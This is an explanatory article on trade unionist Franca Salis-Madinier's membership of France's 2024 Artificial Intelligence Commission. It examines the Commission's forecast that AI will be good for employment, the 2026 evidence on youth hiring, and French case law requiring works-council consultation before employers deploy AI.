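# Franca Salis-Madinier and the 2024 report of France's Artificial Intelligence Commission

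## The Commission and the trade unionist's seat on it

Franca Salis-Madinier, a trade unionist in France, sat on the Artificial Intelligence Commission, a panel of fifteen people that advised the French government on AI from September 2023 to March 2024. She was its only member with a trade-union post. The economist Philippe Aghion co-chaired the Commission with Anne Bouverot, who chaired the board of the École normale supérieure in Paris. The Commission's report, *IA : notre ambition pour la France* ("AI: our ambition for France"), contains 25 recommendations and a plan for about €5 billion a year in public spending. The Commission expected AI to be good for employment overall, and it called social dialogue, the exchange between employers and workers' representatives, the "cornerstone" of AI's use.

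### A union officer with two advisory seats

When the Commission began work, Salis-Madinier was a national secretary of CFDT Cadres, the branch for managers and professionals of the CFDT (Confédération française démocratique du travail), one of France's largest trade-union confederations. Her portfolio covered Europe, digital technology, artificial intelligence and whistleblower protection, according to the prime minister's press release, *La Première ministre, Élisabeth Borne, a installé le premier comité* (Hôtel de Matignon, 2023). The branch had taken up AI well before ChatGPT. A CFDT Cadres brochure (2024) includes nine priorities for AI from a November 2018 declaration, which predicted that the technology would destroy some jobs, create others and potentially alter all of them. Salis-Madinier also wrote *A guide to Artificial Intelligence at the workplace*, a handbook on workers' rights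 over algorithms.

In French labour relations, the "social partners" are the trade unions and the employers' organisations. "Social dialogue" means the sharing of information, consultation and negotiation between employers and workers' representatives, sometimes including the state. Inside a company, much of it takes place through the works council (*comité social et économique*, or CSE), which the employees elect and which the employer must inform and consult on major changes. The council gives an opinion but has no general veto. The CFDT wants works councils to have more power over AI. At its 2022 congress in Lyon, the confederation demanded that they have the right to obtain an expert review of algorithms (CFDT, 2026).

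Her other seat was on the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), an advisory body of the European Union. French texts abbreviate it as CESE, which is also the abbreviation for France's own national council. In February 2025 WAPES (2025), the world association of public employment services, listed her as vice-president of both the committee's section for employment and social affairs and its Workers' Group. The EESC reported that she moderated a workshop on AI and workers at the AI Action Summit that month. She also led the drafting of the committee's opinion on "pro-worker AI" as its rapporteur. In the plenary record (EESC, 2025), she describes two foresight workshops and some 40 experts who contributed to the opinion.

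Those European posts were for a term that ended on 20 September 2025. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2025/1911* (2025) contains the first round of appointments for 2025 to 2030. It includes no French members and leaves late nominations to a further decision, so it does not show whether she still sits on the committee.

### Who sat on the Commission

On 28 August 2023, Élisabeth Borne, then prime minister, promised a gathering of French business leaders that she would set up the panel. She installed it on 19 September as the "generative AI committee", named after the kind of AI that produces text, images or sound. Its members had six months to propose changes to the national AI strategy, which dated from 2018. In its press release, the government said that AI was disrupting work and the organisation of companies, among other things. It then set the country three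 tasks: to train more specialists, to invest so that French innovation would count internationally, and to design rules suited to each sector. Employment was not among these tasks, but Aghion promised in the same release that the panel would analyse AI's effects on jobs, growth and inequality.

The government published the fifteen names with their posts, which fall roughly into these groups:

| Background | Members |
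|---|---|
| Companies | Joëlle Barral (Google), Yann Le Cun (Meta), Arthur Mensch (Mistral), Bernard Charlès (Dassault Systèmes), Nozha Boujemaa (Decathlon; also co-chair of an OECD expert group on AI) |
| Research and higher education | Philippe Aghion (economist, co-chair), Anne Bouverot (École normale supérieure, co-chair), Isabelle Ryl (the PRAIRIE institute in Paris), Gaël Varoquaux (computer scientist) |
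| Law | Alexandra Bensamoun (law professor) |
| Public bodies and former government | Gilles Babinet (president of the national digital council), Cédric O (consultant, former secretary of state for digital affairs) |
| Civil society | Martin Tisné (co-founder of the OGP, the Open Government Partnership) |
| Trade union | Franca Salis-Madinier (CFDT Cadres) |
| No organisation given | Luc Julia (expert in generative AI) |

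Some of these people would fit in more than one row, but however they are classified, only one held a union post. Three worked for companies that build large AI models. Five members came from business, but nobody is listed as an officer of an employers' organisation. The Commission was therefore a panel of AI specialists and economists with one unionist, rather than a forum for unions and employers' organisations.

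*AI* (2024), the English edition of the French Artificial Intelligence Commission's report, includes a chart that counts the participants' expertise under five headings: sovereignty and competitiveness; training, research and technology; ethics, society and creation; public service; and international expertise. The chart has no separate heading for labour relations.

### How it worked

Fifteen rapporteurs assisted the fifteen members, and both groups met in weekly plenary sessions, 23 in all. Bouverot told a parliamentary hearing that these sessions took place on Fridays at the Collège de France. The hearing is recorded in *Audition de Philippe Aghion et Anne Bouverot* (2024), from OPECST, the French parliament's office for assessing science and technology. The Commission also reported about 600 hearings with experts and interested parties, and 200 unsolicited approaches.

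The Commission also consulted the public through Agora, an online application for citizen participation, from mid-December 2023 to mid-January 2024, and received 6,917 responses. Most participants did not fear that AI would abolish or devalue their jobs, though many found it hard to say specifically how it would change their work. Participants asked above all for information and training, and after that they stressed social dialogue.

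The Commission warned in a footnote that the participants were not representative of the French population as a whole, and noted that more men than women had replied. Women expressed the fear of losing their job, or seeing it lose value, more often than men did, as did blue-collar workers and people in intermediate occupations. With too few women in the sample, the share of unworried people is probably too high, at least on that account, but nobody can say by how much because people chose whether to take part. The consultation is decent evidence that people who already cared enough about AI to answer wanted training, but weak evidence of how worried French workers were.

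### What membership meant

The terms on which Salis-Madinier sat on the Commission give no grounds for treating the report's pages on social dialogue as the union's contribution, or her name at the front as her endorsement of the rest.

The government appointed the Commission's members "in a personal capacity, for their expertise in artificial intelligence", according to the Commission. Formally, then, Salis-Madinier did not speak for the CFDT, just as Le Cun did not speak for Meta. By contrast, member states put forward candidates for the European Economic and Social Committee as representatives of employers, workers or other parts of civil society, and she belonged to its Workers' Group.

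However, the CFDT's statement of 13 March 2024, *Faire des travailleurs les acteurs de transformations numériques justes et responsables* (Mathieu, 2024), described the confederation as having taken part in the Commission's work. This may refer to Salis-Madinier's seat, the hearings, or both. Either way, the CFDT could take part without approving the result, and a member who sits in a personal capacity cannot commit her union to it.

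The members gave their "general approval" to the report and its recommendations, which represent "a majority consensus". This wording allows for members who disliked particular passages and for a minority who did not share the consensus. In its chapter on method, the Commission gave no vote counts, named no dissenters and credited no passage to any individual member. The report is therefore not evidence that Salis-Madinier wrote or inspired the section on social dialogue, however close its language is to the CFDT's. Nor is it evidence that she agreed with the employment forecast, or with a proposal as far from her portfolio as dropping certain prior authorisations for access to health data. Attributing any of this to her requires separate evidence, such as a speech, an interview or an article under her own name. The CFDT's official positions are distinct from both the report and her own views,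 and they bind neither the Commission nor, strictly, her.

The Commission also declared itself independent, but only of "the executive and legislative powers". That chapter contains no comparable assurance about the companies for which several members worked. This doesn't show that anyone distorted the conclusions. But the personal-capacity rule mattered a good deal, because it was what separated the expert judgement of an executive or a union officer from the interests of their organisation.

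### The plan and its view of the risks

The Commission handed its report to President Emmanuel Macron on 13 March 2024, a date given in CASD's *Report « IA : notre ambition pour la France »*, a notice from a French data-access centre. The plan has six lines of action:

- a national effort to raise awareness of AI and train people in it, which also makes AI "an object and tool of social dialogue";
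- a shift of savings towards innovation, with a €10 billion "France & AI" fund of private and public money;
- more computing power on French soil;
- easier access to data, including personal health data and cultural archives;
- an "AI exception" to free public researchers from administrative constraints and raise their pay;
- global governance of AI, including a World AI Organization to evaluate and oversee AI systems.

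The public cost would be about €5 billion a year for five years, or 0.3% of total public spending, though the itemised table adds up to slightly more, at €27 billion. Aghion told parliament that France had so far committed about €3 billion of public money to AI over eight years, so the Commission was asking for roughly thirteen times as much per year. The largest items are €7.7 billion for a European industry in AI chips and €5.5 billion for the state's own digital infrastructure. Research into AI's effects on employment would receive €5 million over the whole period. The recommendation on social dialogue has a cost of zero, which may only mean that bargaining needs little public money. The OPECST record shows that Bouverot described seven of the 25 recommendations to parliament as particularly important. Training was the first, and social dialogue was not among them.

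The Commission wrote that the AI systems of the time would not lead to the end of humanity. It mentioned the 2023 declaration in which AI experts ranked the risk of human extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, although its footnote cites a different text, the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a pause in AI development. It reasoned that no system could yet surpass human intelligence in all tasks, and that the danger from one that could was hypothetical and might never materialise. It called for vigilance and a national capacity to evaluate the most advanced models, but said such prospects should not dominate policy. It also concluded, from a test by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, that generative AI gave an attacker no more help with biological weapons than an online search did.

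These judgements were about the systems of early 2024, and the Commission did not assume they would hold indefinitely. In a later chapter it expected machines to overtake humans in more and more fields, gradually and at an uncertain date. The pace matters because a country can evaluate systems and respond in time if progress is slow and visible, but evaluation may come too late if progress is sudden. The Commission thought a sudden jump unlikely, but it offered little argument for this beyond the slow arrival of robots and self-driving cars, which is evidence about machines in the physical world more than about software.

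The Commission's report gave more space to three kinds of risk that were already present: AI systems make errors, reproduce stereotypes and leak confidential information; criminals and propagandists can use them; and their spread can harm society as a whole, above all by concentrating power in a few countries, companies or individuals. A single American company held 80% of the world market for graphics processor design, and generative AI runs on these chips. The Commission wanted competition authorities to act before such positions became more entrenched. It also counted labour-market disruption among these systemic risks, but judged that the danger of massive job destruction "seems limited", though some occupations might change greatly or disappear.

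## Will AI destroy jobs? The report's argument and its weak points

The French Artificial Intelligence Commission based its view that AI would be "generally favorable to employment" on an argument with four steps:

1. AI takes over tasks rather than whole jobs, and nearly every job includes tasks that AI cannot do.
2. Automation affects employment in two opposite ways. Machines take over tasks that people did, which destroys jobs (the crowding-out effect). Automation also makes products cheaper or better, so demand rises and companies hire (the productivity effect).
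3. The evidence so far suggests that the productivity effect is larger.
4. The effect on the number of jobs in France should therefore be positive, even if some occupations shrink or disappear.

The claim about tasks is probably right for most occupations, but AI could still reduce the number of jobs in them. Suppose an office has ten clerks and software can do 40% of each clerk's work. The software cannot replace any of them entirely, because each still has tasks that need a person. But with the software, six clerks could handle the whole workload, and the other four would keep their jobs only if the office found more work. So the argument depends on the productivity effect.

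### What happened in companies that adopted AI

The Commission's main evidence came from an annual survey by Insee, the French statistics office. The Commission took companies that had no AI in 2018 and compared the 321 that had adopted it by 2020 with the 897 that had not. Employment had followed similar trends in the two groups before adoption, but afterwards it grew more in the adopters, mainly because they created new jobs rather than kept more existing ones. The effect was about the same for men and women. Comparing trends removes the effect of lasting differences between the two groups, but some managers may have adopted AI because they were about to expand anyway.

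Companies that used AI for administrative management or marketing reduced their "intermediate administrative and commercial professions", roughly their mid-level office and sales staff, more than companies without it. The Commission's own data therefore show the crowding-out effect in the jobs closest to what the companies used AI for.

A bigger problem with comparing companies is that the one adopting AI can grow at its rivals' expense. Suppose two rivals have 100 workers each. One adopts AI, wins customers from the other and grows to 110 workers, while the other shrinks to 90. The adopter is now 20 workers ahead, but total employment is still 200. If the rival shrinks to 85 instead, the gap widens to 25, which makes AI look better for employment even though five jobs have been lost overall.

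The Commission conceded that competitors without AI were likely to lose jobs. In response, it cited a US study in which Babina, Fedyk and colleagues found that AI adoption went together with higher employment and sales across whole sectors. Sector totals account for losses at rivals in the same sector, but a growing sector can also take customers from other sectors, whose job losses its total leaves out. The finding is also only an association, so it may partly reflect thriving sectors having more money to spend on AI. And it concerns American companies and older, non-generative AI. The study makes the Commission's conclusion more plausible, but it is weak support for a forecast about France.

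If the rival that shrinks is foreign, French employment does rise. Simon Bunel, a Banque de France economist and former rapporteur of the Commission, argued along these lines at a parliamentary hearing in April 2026 (Assemblée nationale, *Effets structurels prévisibles de l'intelligence artificielle sur le marché de l'emploi*, 2026). He said that companies that do not adopt AI will suffer against competitors that do, so the worst outcome for jobs might come from France adopting it too slowly. The deputy Olivier Fayssat objected that a notary's office that went from ten clerks to one would not have ten times as many deeds to draw up. Bunel agreed that companies can gain market share in manufacturing but not necessarily in purely domestic markets such as this one. This limits his argument, since much of the office work that AI could do probably serves domestic customers.

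The Commission's company data also end in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. For generative AI, it relied on two studies of people at work. In one, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied customer-service agents who received an AI assistant. The agents became more productive, and their monthly probability of quitting fell by 8.6 percentage points. The Commission took this to suggest a positive effect on employment, although it had just noted that the researchers reached no conclusion about total employment. The inference is weak because fewer resignations mean fewer vacancies, and an employer whose agents each handle more calls may need fewer of them.

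Hui, Reshef and Zhou, by contrast, found that American freelancers on an online platform had less work and lower incomes after ChatGPT's launch, including the more experienced ones. The platform offered small and medium-sized assignments in fields such as data entry, graphic design and software development. The Commission concluded that the productivity effect dominates on average for company employees, while the crowding-out effect seems greater for self-employed people whose tasks AI can easily replace. But this was the only study in the chapter that measured how much work people got after generative AI arrived. Freelancers may be a special case, or they may just be the first affected, because clients can stop giving them work at any time.

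The evidence on inequality was mixed too. Companies that adopted older kinds of AI later hired more graduates and technical staff, which would widen pay gaps. Generative AI raised productivity most among the least qualified or least productive employees, and the Commission thought this could help them negotiate higher pay. It might also weaken the bargaining position of experienced colleagues whose skills have become less rare.

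### Counting the jobs that AI could do

The Commission's other approach began with the tasks that make up each occupation. Gmyrek, Berg and Bescond, writing for the International Labour Organization (ILO), estimated the probability that AI could take over each task. If AI could do a significant share of an occupation's tasks, they classed the occupation as having high automation potential. If AI could do a few tasks but found most difficult, they classed it as having augmentation potential, because automating those few frees time for the rest. Office workers, for example, risk being replaced, while AI could augment managers' work.

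According to the Commission, 13.4% of jobs have high augmentation potential and 5.1% have high automation potential. It introduced these figures with the words "worldwide and including in developed countries", which leaves unclear what area they cover. It also put high automation potential at 3.5% for jobs held mainly by women and 1.6% for jobs held mainly by men. These add up to 5.1%, so they are presumably shares of all jobs. If so, about two-thirds of the jobs most open to automation are held mainly by women.

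The report's most quotable numbers seem to come from the same 5.1%. Rounded, it becomes the "just 5% of jobs" that AI could directly replace in a country like France, and the other 95% become the "19 out of 20" jobs with tasks that AI cannot perform. This reads too much into the figure. High automation potential means that AI could do much of the work, not necessarily all of it. Jobs outside that group are not safe either, as the office with ten clerks illustrates.

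The Commission also reported a much higher estimate, but based its headline on the ILO's. Using a fairly similar method, Pizzinelli and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) classed 60% of jobs as highly exposed to AI, about half of them with high automation potential. That is around 30% of all jobs, six times the ILO's share.

The economist Antonin Bergeaud adapted the ILO's method to the 222 occupations in the French Labour Ministry's classification. He plotted each occupation's exposure to AI against the share of its tasks that are hard to automate. The most vulnerable occupations have high exposure and few such tasks. The Commission expected major changes in occupations that have high exposure but many hard-to-automate tasks. Better-trained workers in these occupations might benefit while others faced more competition, which could widen pay gaps within each occupation. It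 expected occupations with low exposure to stay largely as they are.

Exposure is the degree to which AI could perform or assist with an occupation's tasks, not the probability that the occupation disappears. The Commission used this distinction to criticize Frey and Osborne's famous 2013 forecast that automation threatened 47% of American jobs within ten to twenty years. Frey and Osborne had judged 70 occupations to be fully automatable and used the characteristics of those occupations to calculate a probability of automation for 632 others. They counted an occupation as threatened if its probability exceeded 0.7. The Commission objected that they had confused exposure with replacement and that their starting judgements were subjective, for instance in betting that self-driving cars would replace truck and cab drivers.

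Both objections are reasonable, but the Commission applied them unevenly. It declared the forecast wrong after ten years, although the forecast period ran to twenty. It wrote that the ILO and IMF studies avoid both errors, yet it listed the task-based approach's dependence on estimated probabilities of replacement as a limitation. If exposure is not the same as job loss, a low figure for automation is not evidence of job creation either. These studies do not measure new demand or hiring, and the Commission acknowledged that they ignore tasks that AI might create. So they cannot support its statement that the approach "predicts a positive effect of AI on employment".

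The Commission called the estimates an upper bound on direct replacement, because they assume that companies would find it profitable to automate everything they could. It said this was far from true in early 2024, but that falling costs would be a key factor. The bound also applies only to the kind of AI the researchers had in mind. At the April 2026 hearing, Axelle Arquié, an economist who co-founded an observatory of threatened and emerging jobs, said that AI agents automate wider production processes and not just isolated tasks. She added that companies had not yet deployed agents widely, but that the prospect made a shock to the labour market more credible.

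### The growth estimate and Aghion's defence

The productivity effect depends on how much AI raises productivity, which the Commission estimated from past technologies. If AI matched electricity in Europe in the 1920s, annual productivity growth in France would rise by 1.3 percentage points. If it matched digital technology in the United States in the late 1990s and early 2000s, the increase would be 0.8 points. Both are large compared with the 0.5% annual growth that France could otherwise expect. After ten years, gross domestic product (GDP) would be €250 billion to €420 billion higher, an increase comparable to the whole output of industry. This boost to growth would end once the entire economy had adopted AI. If AI also made it easier to produce new ideas, growth might rise permanently, but the Commission considered that effect impossible to quantify.

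The estimate doesn't measure the effect on jobs, because it assumes no corresponding change in employment, according to a footnote. It also depends on competition, because the dominant companies that worried the Commission could discourage new ones from entering the market. If they kept the gains as profit instead of lowering their prices, demand, and therefore hiring, would rise less.

Philippe Aghion defended the forecast before parliament on 26 March 2024, in a hearing that OPECST recorded. He relied on the Insee data, which he described as a large sample followed for three or four years. He said that companies that had adopted AI created more jobs than they cut, because it made them more productive and competitive. But a company that becomes more competitive can also take jobs from its rivals, and Aghion did not mention the report's caveat about market share. He did acknowledge that automation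 would threaten jobs in the intermediate administrative and commercial professions. Senator Pascale Gruny asked about low-skilled workers who might not have the means to retrain. Aghion answered that some jobs would have to be "recycled", and he recommended the Danish system of training and "flexicurity", which combines flexible hiring and firing with support for people who lose their jobs.

Aghion also argued that companies in every sector could lose competitiveness if France failed to invest. This is a good reason to adopt AI even if its overall effect on employment is negative, because a country that fell behind could lose jobs to competitors as well as to machines, but it doesn't show that the overall effect is positive.

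### How the forecast stands in 2026

France's economic and social council heard Aghion in September 2024, but its report, CESE (2025), still treated the effect of AI on employment as an open controversy. Two senators, Michallet and Garnier (2026), also called the impact on jobs controversial in *L'entreprise 5.0*, although one of their headings describes a deep transformation of employment rather than net destruction. The French Treasury (DG Trésor) concluded that empirical studies could not yet determine AI's total effect, because too little time had passed and companies' adoption was still limited. It noted that the first layoffs attributed to AI were concentrated in exposed sectors such as finance and computing, but that AI was sometimes a pretext.

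Bunel told the April 2026 hearing that estimates of the share of jobs exposed to AI in developed economies ranged from 5% to 60%, and that the low and high figures would call for entirely different policies. Laure Baquero, a forecaster at Unédic, which manages French unemployment insurance, had surveyed this research in Unédic's *Emploi et IA générative* (2025). She told deputies that the estimates differed because researchers credited generative AI with different abilities, classified occupations differently, and in some cases made assumptions about what society or the law would allow AI to do.

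Such figures are easily misread. SKEMA Publika's *IA et travail* (2026) opens with an estimate, from the credit insurer Coface and Arquié's observatory, that AI threatens nearly 5 million French jobs by the end of the decade. Frédéric Valletoux, who chaired the April hearing, had already pointed out that the study was not a forecast of 5 million lost jobs, since it measured the share of tasks that could be automated and did not count the effect on demand. The Commission had criticised the same mistake of treating exposure to AI as replacement by it.

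Bunel's summary of the research was more cautious than the Commission's forecast. Companies that adopted AI before 2021 had increased employment in jobs that AI did not directly target and reduced it in jobs that AI did. But he said that such studies always lag behind the technology, and that it is hard to separate the effects of AI from those of the Covid crisis. Baquero added that businesses had not yet seen productivity gains from generative AI, since they had barely begun to deploy it throughout their work. Without those gains, the productivity effect would be small.

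Even if AI created more jobs than it destroyed nationally, the transition could be hard. Baquero said the new jobs may require different skills from the lost ones, be in different regions and appear at different times. Arquié recalled that factory workers who lost their jobs when industry declined did not become data scientists, and she doubted that training alone would be enough. The CFDT, which considered the report too optimistic, proposed an insurance scheme for such transitions.

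In March 2026, Insee (2026) reported that employment had been declining for two years in the segments most exposed to AI, notably computer programming, in both France and the United States. The value these segments produced was rising at the same time, and in programming the decline in employment seemed to affect mainly young entrants. This pattern is consistent with higher productivity not leading to more hiring in the sector, though programming jobs can decline for other reasons.

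The closest thing to a new test of the forecast is *Generative AI*, a Banque de France post published on 8 October 2026 by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, including Bunel. It found that permanent hires of young people had fallen more in occupations where generative AI can most easily perform or assist with the tasks. Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026) gives the figures, from a study of more than 1,500 occupations. Since November 2022, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 had dropped by 28.3% in the most exposed occupations and by 7.5% in the least exposed, a gap of 20.8 points. The gap is smaller for older workers. Because hiring also fell in the least exposed occupations, only the gap can plausibly be due to AI, and perhaps not all of it.

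The headline of Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reports a loss of 75,000 permanent contracts a year for young people. That figure refers to hires, not jobs destroyed. Bergeaud and his co-authors also found that fewer contracts were ending, and that total employment at companies that reported using AI intensively did not differ significantly from that at other companies. Employers seem to be hiring fewer people while existing employees stay longer.

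So far, these results fit the Commission's prediction of no mass unemployment, but they do not support its more optimistic claim that AI would increase employment. The companies that adopted AI between 2018 and 2020 grew faster than the others, but the intensive users of 2026 show no such difference. Two of the economists who found this had contributed to the Commission's case.

Limited adoption is also becoming a weaker reason to postpone judging AI's effect on jobs. In a survey from February to April 2026, Genre and Parpais (2026) found that 67% of companies with at least 20 employees in manufacturing, construction and non-financial services other than trade used generative AI, though some were only experimenting with it. The companies expected it to reduce employment moderately within three years.

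## Social dialogue: what the report recommends and what it leaves out

AI changes how people work, whatever its effect on the number of jobs. The French Artificial Intelligence Commission thought AI could take over tedious tasks and give ordinary workers some of the intuition of the best experts. But it could exhaust people if employers filled the time saved with more complex tasks. Algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, monitor or evaluate work, could bring excessive surveillance and a loss of autonomy. The good outcome, which the Commission called "a scenario, not a forecast", would depend on how organisations introduced AI.

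Hence its wish to make social dialogue the "cornerstone" of AI use. How much influence this would give workers is unclear, because dialogue can mean any of four things:

| Form | What happens | Does French law require it when AI comes in? |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The employer tells the works council what it is planning | Yes, for recruitment tools and automated personnel management |
| Consultation | The works council also gives an opinion, which the employer may disregard | Yes, for new technologies and for monitoring employees |
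| Negotiation | The employer and the unions bargain and sign an agreement | The consultation rules do not require it |
| Co-construction | Workers and the employer decide together what a system is for and how people use it, before and during its introduction | The consultation rules do not require it |

The Commission wrote mostly about co-construction, which is well beyond what the law guarantees.

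### What French law already requires

The main rule, Article L2312-8 of the Labour Code, obliges the employer to inform and consult the works council on "the introduction of new technologies" (translation from French Business Law's *Article L2312-8 of the French Labour Code*). The wording predates ChatGPT, since it also appears in the text of the 2017 labour reform that DREETS Normandie (2017), a regional office of the labour administration, published online. The duty applies in companies with at least 50 employees, and the employer may not start the project while the consultation is under way, as the law firm Flichy Grangé explains in *Consultation with the Workers' Council before introducing AI technologies into the company* (2026).

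Under a second rule, an employer must inform the works council before using software to help with recruitment or to automate personnel management, and must consult it before deciding to monitor employees' activity (French Business Law, *Article L2312-38 of the French Labour Code*).

Since early 2025 judges have had to decide when AI counts as a new technology, and they have mostly sided with the works councils. *Quand le CSE stoppe le déploiement de l’IA*, a commentary by the law firm CMS, describes a case that began in January 2024, when a company told its works council about new applications that used AI. The council asked several times for a consultation, and in February 2025 a court in Nanterre halted the deployment. In July 2025, according to CMS's *L’IA suspendue*, a court in Créteil became the first to hold expressly that deploying an AI tool means introducing a new technology under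 Article L2312-8.

The Paris Court of Appeal took the same broad view on 21 May 2026. A media company had set rules for its journalists' use of ChatGPT and similar tools, and had given them an in-house assistant that transcribed recordings, corrected texts and suggested headlines. The court held that a technology is new if it is new to the company, however common it is elsewhere. It made no difference that some employees had already been using AI on their own initiative. According to Flichy Grangé, the court suspended the tools until the company completed the consultation.

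A tool may not have to be new to require consultation. In January 2026 the Nanterre court considered the case of a company that was replacing its software for recording employees' skills. The old program already contained AI, and the new ones did little more. The judge still required a consultation, because the company was extending the tools to all its staff and would use their data in annual reviews. CMS's *Déploiement de l'IA* concludes that effects on work matter more than technical novelty, though the firm considers some of the judges' reasoning in this line of cases legally debatable.

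The duty to consult has limits. In September 2025 a Paris court ruled that the broadcaster France Télévisions did not have to consult on a new version of a personnel chatbot, since the update added nothing likely to affect employees. It did have to consult on a second tool, which was for the whole workforce and might change how work was organised. CMS's *Intelligence artificielle* questions this second finding, because the judge accepted that nobody yet knew the tool's effects. In February 2026 the same court refused to treat a trial of Microsoft's Copilot assistant as a major project requiring consultation. The trial was voluntary and would last four months, and the employer had not yet decided on a full deployment. The judge added that higher productivity is not in itself a danger to health.

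CMS's *Copilot 365 n’est pas un projet important rendant nécessaire la consultation* approves of the Copilot decision and argues that a works council has a right to be consulted only where a technology has foreseeable effects on work or workers. That may be legally correct, but it fits badly with co-construction, because people find out what a tool is good for during a trial. By the time its effects are foreseeable, the employer may have settled most of the questions worth discussing. CMS notes that some recent collective agreements provide for informing the works council before a trial begins.

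### Why workers are seldom involved

The Commission presented its proposal as a way to resolve a dispute between "techno-sceptics", who want a say in how AI is designed because they fear it will worsen working life, and "techno-enthusiasts", who want freedom to experiment. It agreed with the enthusiasts that companies need to experiment, but said the experiments concern training and the organisation of work as well as tools. Mechanical spinning raised productivity only when the textile industry reorganised around large mills, and electricity did so only when factories reorganised. Skills and organisations change more slowly than software, and social dialogue was meant to help companies manage the difference in pace.

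These examples show that reorganisation matters, but not that dialogue does, since the owners of the early mills rarely reorganised production by agreement with their workers. The Commission nevertheless wrote that the spread of AI "will not happen without social dialogue". As a prediction about adoption, this was wrong. Two-thirds of the companies that Genre and Parpais surveyed in early 2026 were using generative AI. *Le développement du dialogue social technologique en France* (2025), a report from Anact, the national agency for working conditions, found that dialogue about it was still rare a few months earlier. A more modest and more plausible claim is that companies may be getting less out of AI, or treating workers worse, than they would have with more dialogue.

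The Commission observed that companies and public bodies make little use of workers' existing rights to be informed and consulted, so workers have little part in these decisions. It blamed the habit of presenting AI as a technical matter, which both workers and employers find hard to grasp. Representatives lack training, and the IT department often works apart from the personnel department, so the people who choose a system are not the ones who deal with the unions. Workers who are left out may become anxious or reject the technology.

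This explanation covers knowledge and organisation but barely covers power. Anact also found a lack of will among some managers, who see works councils as a brake on the race to adopt AI and are tempted to minimise their role or bypass them. Cyril Cosme, who heads the International Labour Organization's office in France, wrote in the preface that French social dialogue still centres on pay and working time, while many people regard the organisation of work as management's business. The court cases support Anact's finding, since the works councils in Nanterre and Créteil knew enough to demand a consultation, and more training would not have made their employers grant it.

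The Commission set two conditions for a dialogue that could deal with AI. The social partners must have training and take an active part in the bodies that discuss AI deployment, and the dialogue must be iterative, like AI projects. The second condition is more demanding because suppliers update their systems and employers find new uses for them, so an opinion given at launch may soon be out of date. But the France Télévisions ruling suggests that employers do not have to reopen the consultation for a new version unless it changes something for employees.

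The Commission also proposed using AI in social dialogue itself. The social partners would help develop a generative AI tool that answers employees' questions on technical, financial and legal matters. It would combine material common to all companies, such as the Labour Code, with the company's own collective agreement and internal rules. Representatives could use it to prepare for works council meetings, and AI could help analyse large amounts of data during negotiations. This could be quite useful to a small union branch that cannot afford a lawyer. But the Commission did not say who would run the tool. If the employer did, representatives would be entering their doubts and negotiating plans into the employer's computer system. An employee could also lose a claim if the tool presented a mistake about the Labour Code as fact.

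### What the three recommendations ask of anyone

Recommendation 2 is to "invest in observation, studies and research into the impact of AI systems", meaning their impact on "the quantity and quality of employment". The Commission praised existing work, such as that of LaborIA, a joint initiative of the Labour Ministry and the computing institute Inria, but found it too scarce. The recommendation is for funding, presumably from the state. It does not oblige companies to give researchers access to their workplaces or publish how AI has affected their jobs, though such studies need this information most.

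Recommendation 3 is to make "social and professional dialogue a tool for co-constructing the uses" of AI systems and "regulating the risks". "Professional dialogue" here means discussion of the work itself among the people who do and organise it, alongside the formal dialogue with representatives. The recommendation names no party that must act and sets no deadline or penalty. A court could not enforce it against an employer who informed the works council, heard its objections and went ahead anyway. The Commission also wanted to modernise and strengthen the labour inspectorate and train its staff, which might have given the dialogue more force, but the recommendation does not mention this.

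Recommendation 7 is to "Invest in continuing vocational training for the workforce and in training schemes around AI." The Commission wanted the state to show "humility" in this area. It reasoned that companies have an interest in training their staff, and that some don't yet do so partly because nobody knows which skills the changed occupations will need. It therefore wanted public money to help map those needs, clarify a crowded market in courses and train jobseekers. It cited the postal group La Poste as a model for setting aside €500 million over five years for training. Uncertainty is a reasonable explanation, but employers may also hold back because a trained employee can leave for a competitor, and a better map of skills doesn't reduce that risk. The recommendation creates no new entitlement for employees or duty for employers.

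The commission could have recommended obligations, even though as an advisory panel it could not impose them. For example, it could have recommended that employers be required to negotiate before deploying AI or to consult works councils during trials. It also suggested in passing that AI's gains might allow shorter working hours, but did not make this a recommendation.

### Is existing law enough?

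One reason for this restraint was the Commission's view that the existing legal framework, including labour law and data protection law, "for the moment appears sufficient" to ensure that AI is deployed in a worker-friendly way, provided that the rules are effective in practice. Its example was a €32 million fine that the data protection authority, the CNIL, imposed on Amazon France Logistique, which runs the company's French warehouses. Brussels Signal's *French regulator hammers Amazon with €32 million fine over ‘intrusive staff surveillance’* (2024) lists three complaints: Amazon tracked how long employees' scanners were inactive, measured how fast employees scanned items, and kept all the resulting data for too long. The Commission thought the same framework could help prevent abusive algorithmic management.

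A ruling made after the Commission's March 2024 report has weakened this example. On 23 December 2025 the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, cut the fine to €15 million. According to PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32m to €15m over warehouse monitoring*, the court overturned key findings of the CNIL and held that some of the real-time productivity tracking was lawful. The ruling means that the law protects warehouse workers less than the Commission believed, though one could also read it as a correction of an overzealous regulator.

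Even the original fine was limited evidence. The CNIL inspected Amazon's premises in November 2019 and imposed the penalty more than four years later. *Amazon France Logistique*, an entry in Enforcement Tracker's database of fines, lists only provisions of the EU's data protection regulation, such as the requirement to collect no more data than necessary. That regulation can stop an employer from gathering too much information about its staff, but it is much less help to someone whose job AI has made duller or more intense. A fine after the event also gives workers no part in the decision to install the system.

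CNIL's *Décisions automatisées* announces a later and much larger penalty of nearly €825 million against Uber over automated decisions, which may be a better example. Like the earlier penalty, it is for a system already in use.

The consultation rulings are better evidence that French law can work, because the courts stopped employers before or during deployment, using a provision that was already in force when the Commission wrote its report. But the works councils had to sue, and they won only the right to be heard. Existing law may well be sufficient for larger companies if "worker-friendly" means that employers must listen, but it falls short of the Commission's own standard if the term means co-construction.

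### What the CFDT and Salis-Madinier had already asked for

CFDT Cadres had made similar demands more than five years earlier. Its *Intelligence artificielle* (2018) listed nine priorities, of which the seventh was an overhaul of initial and lifelong training and the eighth was social dialogue at every level, from the company to the whole sector. The union deplored the absence of consultation and negotiation over AI. It wanted employers to involve workers and their representatives early, through existing bodies such as works councils.

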